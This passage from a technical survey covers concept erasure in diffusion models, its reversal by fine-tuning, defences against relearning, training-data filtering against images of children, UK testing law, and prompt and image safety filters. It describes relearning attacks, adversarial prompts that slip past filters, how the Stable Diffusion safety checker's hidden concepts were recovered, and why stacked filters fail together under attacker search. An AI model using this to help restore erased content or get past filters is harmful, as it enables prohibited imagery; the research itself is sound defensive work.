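Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified model in which the whole network is a single matrix W, which multiplies a noisy picture x to estimate the noise n. Training lowers the average of ‖Wx − n‖². The share of the original signal that remains in x is a, as in the last section's noising formula. The erased concept occupies a set of directions C, and perfect erasure means W's output has no component in C.

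The erased model therefore estimates zero noise in C, but training adds noise in every direction, including those in C. The estimate is wrong there even when the picture is harmless, and the gradient works to correct it. Let S be the set of directions that the fine-tuning gradients span. The size of the gradient's component in C then obeys

‖gradient in C‖ ≥ 2√(1 − a)·√ω

where ω measures how far S and C overlap. It is the squared cosine of the largest angle between any direction in S and the subspace C. Whenever ω is above zero, fine-tuning must push the weights back into the erased directions.

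In two dimensions, suppose the erased direction is horizontal and every fine-tuning gradient lies along one line at 60° to it. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so ω is 0.25. For pictures with a = 0.75, the component in the erased direction is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. At 84°, the bound falls to about 0.10, and it reaches zero only when the line is vertical.

How far the weights then move depends on how much the fine-tuning pictures vary in the erased direction. If λ is that variance, a step that lowers the loss as far as the gradient allows moves the weights in C by at least

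‖gradient in C‖ / [2(aλ + 1 − a)]

With a gradient of 0.5 and a = 0.75, the weights move at least 0.25 when λ is 1 and at least 0.77 when λ is 0.1. Training on pictures that barely vary in the erased direction can therefore move the weights further in that direction, because the loss is flatter there and limits the step less.

The bound guarantees nothing when S has more dimensions than C, because S must then contain a direction perpendicular to C, which makes ω zero. Fine-tuning on hundreds of varied pictures probably spans more directions than a single concept does. The analysis also shows only that the weights become active in C again, not that they return to their old values. It helps explain why erased directions do not stay empty, but not why the same celebrity's face reappears, which requires that information about the face survived somewhere in the generator.

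### What fast relearning proves

The celebrity result is strong evidence that ESD suppressed the faces without removing them. The fine-tuning images showed none of the erased celebrities, so the model could not have learned their faces from those images. Some of the surviving information may be in the text encoder, which has its own associations with famous names, but users of an open-weight model have the text encoder too.

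The inference is weaker for unsafe content. A violent picture can combine weapons, blood and injured bodies, all of which a model may have learned from permitted images. Erasure often damages a model's general ability to generate images, and harmless fine-tuning may repair it, so some of the unsafe content that returns could come from the repaired model combining these familiar elements.

Training on the erased concept is harder still to interpret, because the new images show the model the concept it is supposed to have lost. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmless images and, separately, on images of the erased concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity after the longest training run they tried. The share for the original model was 97.2%.

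| Method | Before fine-tuning | After harmless images | After harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u (η = 1) | 6.3% | 14.8% | 53.5% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 53.5% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 57.8% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning on harmless images raised the rates, but far less than it did for celebrities erased with ESD. UCE's rate rose by ten percentage points, although it had been very stable for celebrities. Harmful images had a much larger effect, though no method's rate came close to the original model's. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) likewise finds that concepts erased with UCE and ESD return after light fine-tuning, and concludes that the edits often leave intact the model's underlying ability to generate those concepts.

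Another explanation, from Gao and colleagues, is that concepts the model is supposed to keep, such as skin, are related to nudity and make it easier to relearn. If so, a model never trained on nude images would also learn to generate them quickly, provided it had learned enough about people.

The never-taught model described in the last section can also separate these two explanations. A researcher trains it and the erased model on the same new images of the concept. If T_erased and T_never are the numbers of steps they need to reach the same success rate, the saving is

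1 − T_erased / T_never

In the earlier example of an erased model that relearns horses in a tenth of the steps, the saving is 90%.

If the edit slows the model's learning in general, it can hide how much of the erased concept remains. Suppose the erased model needs 800 training steps to draw churches and the never-taught model needs 1,000, which looks like nearly complete removal. The researcher should then train both models on something neither has seen, such as a newly designed toy. If the erased model takes four times as long to learn the toy, an undamaged model with the same knowledge of churches might have needed only 200 steps to draw them, 80% fewer than the never-taught model.

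Suriyakumar and colleagues did not train a model that had never been taught the erased concepts, so their tasks still lack that comparison. It would probably only confirm the obvious for celebrities, but it could change the conclusion for violence and nudity. Models trained on filtered data, which the next section covers, come closer to providing this comparison.

### Training a model to resist later training

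Several defences account for later fine-tuning during erasure. The developer simulates how a user might fine-tune the released weights, then adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuned model is still safe.

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, treat this as one optimisation inside another:

maximise over θ: L(θ, φ\*), where φ\* minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ is the set of released weights, φ is whatever the attacker trains, and L is the attacker's training error on the unwanted concept. The inner problem minimizes this error over φ, as the attacker would. The outer problem chooses θ so that the error is large even after the attacker's training. Solving the inner problem fully would be too slow, so IMMA takes only one attacker training step before each adjustment of θ.

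Zheng and Yeh started from ESD models with one of ten objects erased. Without IMMA, three passes of LoRA training over 20 pictures of the object raised a classifier's average accuracy on it from 1.3% to 45.5%. With IMMA, the average reached only 2.2%. Accuracy without IMMA varied widely between objects, reaching 91.0% for parachutes but only 2.0% for cassette players. That gap may reflect how easy each object is to learn as much as how much of it ESD had left in the model.

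IMMA reduced accuracy on the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%, which Zheng and Yeh acknowledge as a limitation. It also helped less with nudity than with objects. After fine-tuning on unsafe images, the model without IMMA produced about 60% fewer detections of nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and the model with IMMA produced about 80% fewer. IMMA therefore cut the remaining detections by about half but did not eliminate them. In most tests, IMMA protected against only one concept at a time, while a developer would want to cover many.

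Meta-unlearning, a defence by Gao and colleagues, adds two aims to an existing erasure method. After simulated harmful training, the model should still fit the erased concept badly, and it should also get worse at harmless related concepts. The second aim makes the gradients for the erased and retained images point in opposing directions, so a training step that improves the model on one worsens it on the other. Someone who tries to restore nudity should therefore also damage the model's pictures of people.

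Meta-unlearning slowed relearning but did not prevent it. After the longest run on harmful images, the nudity rate was 38.0% with meta-unlearning and 53.5% without it for ESD, 43.0% and 57.8% for UCE, and 15.5% and 22.5% for RECE. The unprotected ESD model had reached 23.2% by the first measurement, and the protected one took at least twice as long to pass that level. The self-destruction was partly temporary. One step of harmful training left the model unable to draw a recognisable woman, but within twelve steps the ability had begun to return, at lower quality. Meta-unlearning worked better against harmless fine-tuning, where ESD's rate after the longest run was 4.2% instead of 14.8%. It did almost nothing against altered prompts, which succeeded 62.7% of the time against RECE with meta-unlearning and 64.8% of the time against RECE alone.

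ResAlign, a more recent method, concentrates on harmless fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, argue that erasure fails because it makes one setting of the weights safe and ignores the settings nearby, which even harmless training can reach. ResAlign minimises

H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

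H is a harmfulness loss, which is low when the model fits harmful images badly, and R penalises changes to the model's handling of harmless prompts. θ_FT denotes the weights after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracketed term measures how much harmfulness the fine-tuning restores. The constants α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

To reduce the bracket, the developer has to know how a change in the released weights would affect the fine-tuned ones. Tracing that effect through every training step takes too much memory. ResAlign instead assumes that fine-tuning ends close to where it began, at the weights θ′ that minimise

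F(θ′) + ½‖θ′ − θ‖²

where F is the user's training loss. For a single weight, setting the derivative to zero and differentiating again shows that a small change in θ changes θ_FT by 1/(1 + h) times as much, where h is the curvature of F at the endpoint. If h is 3, moving the released weight by 0.04 moves the fine-tuned weight by only 0.01. ResAlign can therefore estimate which of its changes will outlast the user's training. It repeats the simulation with different datasets and training methods, so that the protection does not depend on one of them.

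Li and colleagues report that ResAlign kept models safer than earlier methods did across many datasets and kinds of fine-tuning, including when the user's data included some harmful images. Its central assumption is that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to where they started. That is reasonable for someone who briefly teaches a model a new style, but less so for a determined attacker, who can keep training until the weights have moved far from their starting point.

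*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a hardening step that developers can add to any erasure method. The step identifies the directions most likely to restore the erased concept and projects fine-tuning gradients away from them, much as the linear model would suggest. In an illustrated example, fine-tuning on unrelated data restored Van Gogh's style in the model without hardening but not in the model with it. To the extent that the method works by projecting the gradients of later training, whoever does that training has to cooperate.

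Attackers have also improved their methods. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a relearning attack that reverses erasure by leading fine-tuning-based methods, and a defence that it reports is more resistant. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) presents another attack, designed to work across network architectures. A defence may fail against later training methods even if it resists the ones its developers simulated.

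### Open weights and fine-tuning services

For someone releasing open weights, these defences are more useful against accidents than against attacks. Meta-unlearning kept most of the nudity from returning after harmless fine-tuning, such as a user might do with holiday photographs. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when such a user unknowingly brings back prohibited content. A developer who advertises a model as safe to build on should at least test it after ordinary fine-tuning, since a test at release cannot detect resurgence.

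Someone who wants to restore an erased concept can choose the images, the training method and how long to train. Under Creţu and colleagues' standard for open weights, relearning the concept should take about as much effort as training the model from scratch, which is 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Common ways of adapting a model need an hour or less. A defence that made relearning ten times slower would raise that hour to ten, and no published test suggests a slowdown close to the factor of 150,000 that the standard would require.

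Providers that sell fine-tuning but keep the weights have better options, because they control the training. They can restrict which weights change, apply a projection, test every customised model before anyone uses it, and keep their prompt and image filters in place afterwards. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that customers of such services can weaken a model's safeguards even with harmless data, so screening the uploaded images is not enough.

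## Filtering the training data

Erasure and its defences start from a model that has already learned the concept. A developer can instead remove images of the concept from the training data before training the model. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers have called this the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities.

Let D be the full dataset and D_C the images in it that show any concept on a list C. The developer trains the model on D \ D_C, the rest of the dataset. The developer must choose which concepts to list, how to define and detect each one, and which parts of the generator to train from scratch. Choosing the list is difficult because a generator can combine concepts that it learned separately.

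Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to draw a hedgehog in a top hat, and the training data contains 1,000 pictures of hedgehogs, 2,000 of top hats and three that show both. Deleting those three leaves 997 pictures of hedgehogs and 1,997 of top hats, and a capable generator can probably still combine the two. To block the combination, the developer has to delete every picture of a hedgehog or every picture of a top hat, and the model then loses that concept in harmless pictures too.

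Sexual images of children pose the same problem, so deleting known abuse images is not enough. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. According to Creţu and colleagues, many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow the non-profits' recommendations, but nobody had tested whether this kind of filtering works.

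### Models trained without people or without nudity

The hard case mentioned earlier, a model trained without any pictures of people, was a version of GLIDE, an early diffusion model from OpenAI. Nichol and colleagues removed those pictures to keep the model from generating harmful images of people, and this worked against the prompts they tried. Few developers could do the same, because most users expect a generator to draw people.

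Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 more narrowly. Each image in the source dataset, LAION-5B, came with an automatically generated score for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the company left out images with high scores. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues described earlier, the resulting model still produced a little over half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4, a much smaller reduction than ESD achieved.

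This comparison doesn't show that filtering is inherently weaker than erasure. Some nudes may have scored below the cut-off and stayed in the data, or the model may have assembled nudity from swimwear, paintings and medical pictures. Even a perfect detector would fix only the first problem. Creţu and colleagues complain that developers have filtered by rule of thumb, without defining the concept they want to remove, which makes failures like this hard to explain.

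### Detecting the images to remove

Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children because "child" is narrower and easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers anyone under 18, in paintings and partial views as well as photographs, because a model can combine a shape from one kind of picture with a texture from another.

Researchers tested more than 20 automatic detectors for images of children on two sets of labelled images. Some looked for words in captions, some estimated ages from faces, and others used a vision-language model to check whether the picture showed a child. On 10,000 images of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, the best caption-only method found 58.8% of the images of children, the best image-only method found 87.9%, and a combination of the two found 93.9%.

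The combined detector also flagged 35% of the images without children. Only about one image in six in this sample showed a child, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged images did not. Deleting every flagged image would remove many harmless pictures.

The number of images that a filter misses grows with the dataset. If a share p of N images shows the concept and the detector finds a share t of those, the number left is

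N × p × (1 − t)

If 7% of the images in a two-billion-image dataset show children, a detector that finds 93.9% of those 140 million images would miss about 8.5 million. If a model could learn a concept from 1,000 images, and a dataset had 140 million images of it, the detector would need to find more than 99.999% of them to leave fewer than 1,000. Some images probably teach a model much more than others, and Creţu and colleagues suggest identifying these so that developers can concentrate on detecting them.

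Processing time is another obstacle. Creţu and colleagues estimate that labelling a dataset of this size one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. Running many copies of the detector at once would shorten this but require more hardware, and some commercial detectors limit how quickly customers can submit images.

### Training on the filtered data

Nobody may lawfully generate abuse images to test a filter, so Creţu and colleagues used images of a child wearing glasses as a substitute. They trained pairs of models from scratch using the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights, image order and random noise, so any difference between them should come from the filter. One pair used CC3M and the other used LAION-Face, a much larger collection of pictures of faces.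 The most sensitive detector was too expensive to use on LAION-Face, and the one they used instead found 87.3% of the images of children.

Paid raters scored each generated picture from −3 (very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). A score of 1 or more counted as a success. The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, calculated with the formula introduced earlier.

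| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Images of children that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Images of children left, estimated | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Queries needed after filtering, prepared prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Queries needed after filtering, automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |
| Increase in apparent age, prepared prompts | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
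| Increase in apparent age, automated prompt search | 6.5 years | 6.6 years |

Only about 0.6% of the images in the filtered CC3M data still showed children, yet twelve queries were enough, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per query. At the five seconds per image assumed earlier, twelve queries take one minute.

With the prepared prompts, the filter lowered raters' confidence by more than two points compared with the unfiltered models and raised the children's average apparent age from between 7 and 8 to about 15. That average suggests that some of the successes were pictures of older teenagers, whom two raters could easily classify differently. Counting only whether a picture shows someone under 18 therefore understates what the filter changed, but the gap in apparent age is weak evidence of how much protection it gives.

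Creţu and colleagues infer from the lower numbers for LAION-Face that filtering protects less when the dataset is larger. This is plausible, but LAION-Face also had a weaker filter and far more pictures of people, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Commercial datasets are larger still, but a company that could afford to label them by hand might achieve a much higher detection rate.

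Further training on pictures of the filtered concept undid most of the protection. Afterwards, the filtered CC3M model needed one more query than the unfiltered model, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra queries. The gap in apparent age shrank to about three years. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight models. Their conclusion about open-weight models is fair when someone is willing to train the model, but the filtered model was harder to misuse as released.

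### A concept missing from the data

These results do not show what a perfect filter would achieve, because an imperfect one leaves the model some examples to learn from. To approximate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon. The character appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained, so the training data was in effect perfectly filtered for this one concept.

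The model never drew Sprigatito from its name or from 20 written descriptions, each tried five times. The 100 failures with descriptions imply, with 95% confidence, that such prompts succeed less than about 3% of the time on average. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, according to one of the researchers, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model connect it with cats, so the team repeated the training with its letters scrambled. When they trained only the denoising network, the model learned the character and could put it in a forest, but could not reliably give it glasses. When they also trained the text encoder, it succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts. Learning to draw a new thing was therefore partly separate from learning to combine it with others on request, as in the small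 models that Park and colleagues studied.

This result also supports the earlier caution that fast relearning doesn't prove a concept survived erasure. Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data contained no images of Sprigatito, yet the model needed little further training to draw the character, presumably because it had already learned about cats and cartoon animals.

### Damage to related concepts

Filtering can also damage a model's pictures of things that often appear alongside the deleted concept. Creţu and colleagues first compared their models using CMMD, which measures how much the overall statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. In all but two cases, they found no statistically significant change. An average over many subjects can hide damage to a few, so they also generated 50 pictures each for "playground", "mother" and "woman".

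The filtered LAION-Face model drew playgrounds less reliably, but the filtered CC3M model did not. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playground pictures usually belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds too. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, which would have left plenty of empty playgrounds to learn from.

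Filtering did not make mothers harder to generate, and in some cases made them easier, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers contained fewer children. The generated mothers looked older, however. For both "mother" and "woman", the filtered LAION-Face model produced more paintings and other stylised images, and fewer photographs.

Some of this damage could have come from the many harmless pictures that the detector flagged by mistake, so Creţu and colleagues trained two more models on data filtered by detectors that made fewer of these mistakes. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer significantly more stylised. On CC3M, however, the new filter made playgrounds harder for the model to draw and mothers more stylised, neither of which had happened before. A larger dataset would probably make related concepts easier to learn, but if a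 filter removes more pictures of one kind of mother than another, the bias will remain however large the dataset is.

After Stability AI released a version of Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, users posted pictures it had generated of people with misplaced limbs and distorted bodies. Many used similar reasoning to blame the removal of nudes from the training data. This explanation is plausible, since artists learn anatomy from nudes and a model might too, but the pictures alone can't confirm it because Stable Diffusion 3 also differed from earlier versions in its network, text encoders and training method. Testing it would require two models trained identically except for the filter, as in Creţu and colleagues' study. That study found that filtering can distort related concepts, but it filtered out images of children and did not measure anatomical errors.

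*Pristine Models* (2026) proposes a way to keep some of what filtering discards. It treats a model trained on all the data as the reference for quality and one trained only on safe data as the reference for safety. The method trains a model on all the data but encourages it to separate what it learns from unsafe images into a part to keep and a part the developer can remove. In tests on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and CC12M (a set of captioned web images), the method suppressed chosen concepts while keeping benefits of training on the full data, including image quality and the ability to combine concepts.

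The same ability to combine concepts could help a model reassemble the removed concept. The part that stays also contains knowledge learned from unsafe images, which a strictly filtered model would lack. Anyone relying on this method for an open-weight model should therefore test it with learned embeddings and further training, as well as ordinary prompts.

### What a harmless proxy can show

Researchers can usually test the prohibited concept itself when it is adult nudity, as the studies in earlier sections did, but for sexual images of children they need a proxy, a lawful concept that resembles the prohibited one in relevant ways. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

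The proxy gives direct evidence about one part of the prohibited combination. The filter was supposed to stop the models from drawing children, but they still did, so this part of the defence failed regardless of any assumption about glasses.

It is much less certain how easily a model would combine that part with something else. Adding glasses to a face changes only a small part of the picture. All the proxy images show faces, and any visible bodies are clothed. Prohibited images are more complex, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two kinds of image. Results can differ even among simple accessories, as Park and colleagues found with women in hats. The figure of twelve queries therefore applies to glasses and cannot be used as an estimate for illegal content.

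The uncertainty is more serious when a defence passes. If a simple combination gets past a filter within a dozen attempts, the developer has little reason to trust the filter against a determined offender. But if the model had never drawn a child wearing glasses, it might still have drawn some other combination, or drawn this one in response to prompts that nobody tried. Creţu and colleagues also doubt that the number of queries could ever prove a defence sufficient, because offenders may have a lot of computing power and be willing to wait days.

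A better test would use several proxies of increasing complexity. The unfiltered model has to be able to draw each proxy, or the proxy's absence from the filtered model's pictures couldn't be attributed to filtering. More complex proxies would therefore need larger training runs, which few university groups can afford.

### The law on testing in the United Kingdom

In the UK it is illegal to make or possess sexual images of children, including images generated by AI. A developer that tests whether its own model will produce them may therefore break this law. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for such material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. As a result, they cannot check directly whether their safeguards work.

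Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The defence can cover testing whether a technology has been made or adapted to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used that way. Section 112 lists the offences, which include those on indecent photographs of children, extreme pornography and creating purported intimate images of adults.

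Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only let ministers make regulations. A tester has no defence until regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by late summer 2026. According to the memorandum, Parliament must approve the regulations in draft because they would create a defence to serious crimes. The regulations may set conditions for testers, make it an offence punishable by a fine to break them, and charge fees to recover the government's costs.

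When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they said authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. According to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing*, the government also planned a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks of illegal material. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted testing to be compulsory, but section 111 does not require it.

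The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. It still matters for testing, because a tester checking whether a safeguard survives further training may have to possess an altered model. Section 112 lists the new offence, so the regulations could protect authorised testers from it too.

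Authorised testing could also show how far to trust proxies. A tester could run a lawful proxy and the prohibited test on the same models, then publish only how well one predicted the other. If models that failed the proxy usually failed the prohibited test too, researchers without authorisation would have a sounder basis for using the proxy. If the results were unrelated, a developer could not claim that a model was safe because it had passed the proxy.

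## Filters on prompts and finished images

A safety filter blocks a prompt before the generator draws anything, or a finished picture before the user sees it. It doesn't change the model itself, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch it off, however accurate it is. On a hosted service, users can't switch it off, so its value depends on its miss rate, which is the share of prohibited prompts or pictures it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless ones it blocks.

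### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The first public version of Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, included a filter on finished images. Its developers had added the filter to the code three days before the release and did not document how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out the filter's rule from the code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

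The checker passes the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder to get a vector v. It then compares v with 17 stored vectors, each made by CLIP's text encoder from a word or phrase for something prohibited. It replaces the picture with a black square if, for any stored vector c_i,

cos(v, c_i) > t_i − a

where t_i is a threshold set separately for each concept. The term a is normally zero. It becomes positive when the picture is also close to one of three "special care" vectors, which makes the filter stricter. Suppose a threshold is 0.20 and a picture's similarity to that concept is 0.195. The picture normally passes, but if it also resembles a special-care concept and a is 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.19 and the checker blocks it.

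The code contained only the vectors, not the words behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit content. Rando's team encoded long lists of candidate words and looked for matches, recovering 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and finding very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special-care concepts all referred to children. The checker did not cover violence, gore or pictures of real people, so even its stricter setting had no effect on violent images of children.

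The checker was also unreliable at detecting sexual content. It represents the whole picture as one vector, so a prohibited detail counts for less when the picture contains many other things. Rando and colleagues suggest checking parts of the picture separately. The checker also raised false alarms. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or simply "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the sexual concepts.

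Researchers still used the checker in 2025. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran it on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and had three vision-language models (language models that can also read images) vote on whether each picture was harmful. For prompts asking for sexual content, the checker blocked 16.5% of the pictures and let through another 60.3% that the models voted harmful. It therefore caught at most about a fifth of the harmful pictures. For violent prompts it blocked 1.5%, as expected of a filter that doesn't check for violence.

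Large hosted services now combine several checks. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov et al., 2026) reports that DALL-E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 use prompt classifiers, moderation of finished images and generators trained to avoid prohibited content. Developers who run their own generator can use open "guard" models, such as LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, which are vision-language models adapted for moderation.

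### What each kind of filter examines

| Filter | What it examines | What it typically misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Single words in the prompt | Requests that avoid the listed words | Bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" |
| Prompt classifier | The wording of the whole prompt | Indirect requests, and harmless prompts that happen to yield a prohibited picture | Crime or violence in a video game |
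| Check on the text embedding | The vector that the text encoder makes from the prompt | Prompts unlike its training examples, and anything that enters by another route | Harmless prompts that lie near prohibited ones |
| Image classifier | The finished picture | Categories and visual styles missing from its training | Swimwear |
| Vision-language model | The picture, a written policy and sometimes the prompt | Harm that depends on facts outside the picture, and some hate symbols | Harmless pictures on a hateful theme |

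A prompt classifier evaluates the wording of a prompt, but the generator responds to the embedding, the vectors that its text encoder produces from that prompt. Some adversarial prompts look like gibberish but have embeddings close to those of prohibited content. Checking the embedding itself avoids this mismatch. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the embedding back into ordinary words and then screens those words.

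*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) skips the translation. CLIP's text encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and the marker's vector acts as a summary of the whole text. Qi and colleagues collected 19,860 of these vectors from harmless captions and from prompts written to produce prohibited pictures. They used about 80% of the vectors to train a small three-layer network that scores a prompt from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Prompts that score above 0.5 go straight to the generator.

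They compared this network with six other filters. The table shows the share of sexual prompts from I2P that each filter let through, followed by the share of harmless captions from Conceptual Captions and COCO that it let through.

| Filter | Sexual prompts let through | Harmless passed, Conceptual Captions | Harmless passed, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 99.00% | 99.00% |
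| AWS Comprehend | 85.00% | 96.00% | 98.75% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.00% | 98.00% | 99.85% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 40.28% | 97.68% | 99.43% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 27.17% | 52.34% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.00% | 70.60% | 64.87% |
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 99.30% | 99.85% |

The miss rates for the text filters overstate the danger, because the study counts every prompt that passes as a successful attack, regardless of the image the generator produces. Without any filter, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced detectable nudity for only 60% of these prompts. Many I2P prompts are mild or ambiguous, so a general text moderation service may be right to let them through. COCO is a fairer test of SafeGuider's false alarms than Conceptual Captions, because SafeGuider's network was trained on other examples from Conceptual Captions.

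Qi and colleagues also tried prompts that an optimiser had adjusted with full knowledge of the filter. The share of prompts that both passed the filter and produced nudity rose from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. They explain that the two aims conflict because a prompt whose summary vector looks harmless tends to produce a harmless picture. The result is encouraging, but the filter's own developers ran the tests and covered only a few kinds of attack.

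Filters on finished pictures have a different weakness, which is that most learned from a limited range of images. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them on about 10,000 labelled pictures in 11 categories, some from the web and some AI-generated. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of prohibited pictures a filter catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

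F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On sexual images, Stable Diffusion's safety checker had an F1 score of 0.833 for pictures from the web and 0.727 for generated ones. For comparison, a filter that catches 80% of prohibited pictures and is right in 75% of its alarms scores 0.77. Two other nudity detectors also scored lower on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to styles that are common in generated pictures but rare in the detectors' training data.

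GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, had the best overall score at 0.709 and covered all 11 categories, while most of the smaller classifiers covered only a few. But it did badly on hateful images, where it caught 86% but also flagged 43% of the harmless pictures. Q16, a small classifier built on CLIP, caught 69% and flagged 17%. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20. At that price, a service that made 3 billion pictures a week would spend $60 million a week to check them.

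Newer guard models are smaller but have gaps of their own. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) reports that text-only guards do poorly on images, and that guards trained on text-image pairs struggle when given only an image. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five guard models on pictures whose harm lies in what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Such pictures may contain no blood or nudity. The test used 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed were harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds.

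Given only the picture, the guards flagged between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 14.6% of the harmful pictures from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also had the prompt, which often reveals the purpose of a document or diagram. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, flagged 62.6% when Zhu and colleagues gave it a general safety policy and 90.8% when they had it check separate conditions for each kind of harmful use. It flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, so its false-alarm rate on such pictures is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

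### Whether two filters fail together

A provider can put a filter on prompts and another on finished pictures, so that a prohibited request has to get past both. Suppose the prompt filter misses 10% of prohibited requests and the image filter misses 5% of the resulting pictures. The share that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(prompt filter misses) × P(image filter misses, given that the prompt filter missed)

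If the two filters' errors are independent, the image filter misses 5% of the prohibited requests that get past the prompt filter, so 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all prohibited requests succeed. But the image filter's misses may all be among the requests that the prompt filter also missed. In that case it misses half of them, and 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% succeed. Out of 100,000 prohibited requests, 500 succeed in the first case and 5,000 in the second. The image filter reduces the prompt filter's misses by a factor of 20 or a factor of two, depending on how much the filters' errors overlap, which can't be determined from their published error rates.

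Prompt filters and image filters probably miss some of the same content. Both may rely on CLIP and inherit the same odd associations. Their policies may also omit the same category, as Stable Diffusion's checker omitted violence, so a request in that category passes both filters. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both GPT-4V and Q16 had classed as safe, including some with neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. These two classifiers differ greatly in size and design, so combining different classifiers doesn't guarantee that one will catch what the other misses. The count alone doesn't show whether their errors coincided more often than chance would predict.

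Coinciding errors are the more likely case when an attacker is searching for gaps. The 0.5% is an average over a fixed set of requests, most of which were never adapted to the filters. An attacker keeps what works and changes what doesn't, so later attempts concentrate on the region where both filters fail. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts can succeed through repetition. By the formula for repeated queries, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt needs 598 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and one with a 5% chance needs only 59.

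A provider can make two filters less likely to make the same mistake by choosing ones that examine different things. An image filter that doesn't receive the prompt can't be misled by its wording. But Llama Guard 4 caught three times as many harmful pictures when it also had the prompt. The prompt is useful evidence on ordinary requests, but when a user has disguised it, an image filter that relies on it may repeat the first filter's mistake. Running the image filter both with and without the prompt, and blocking the picture if either run flags it, would keep both advantages but require twice the computation and produce more false alarms.

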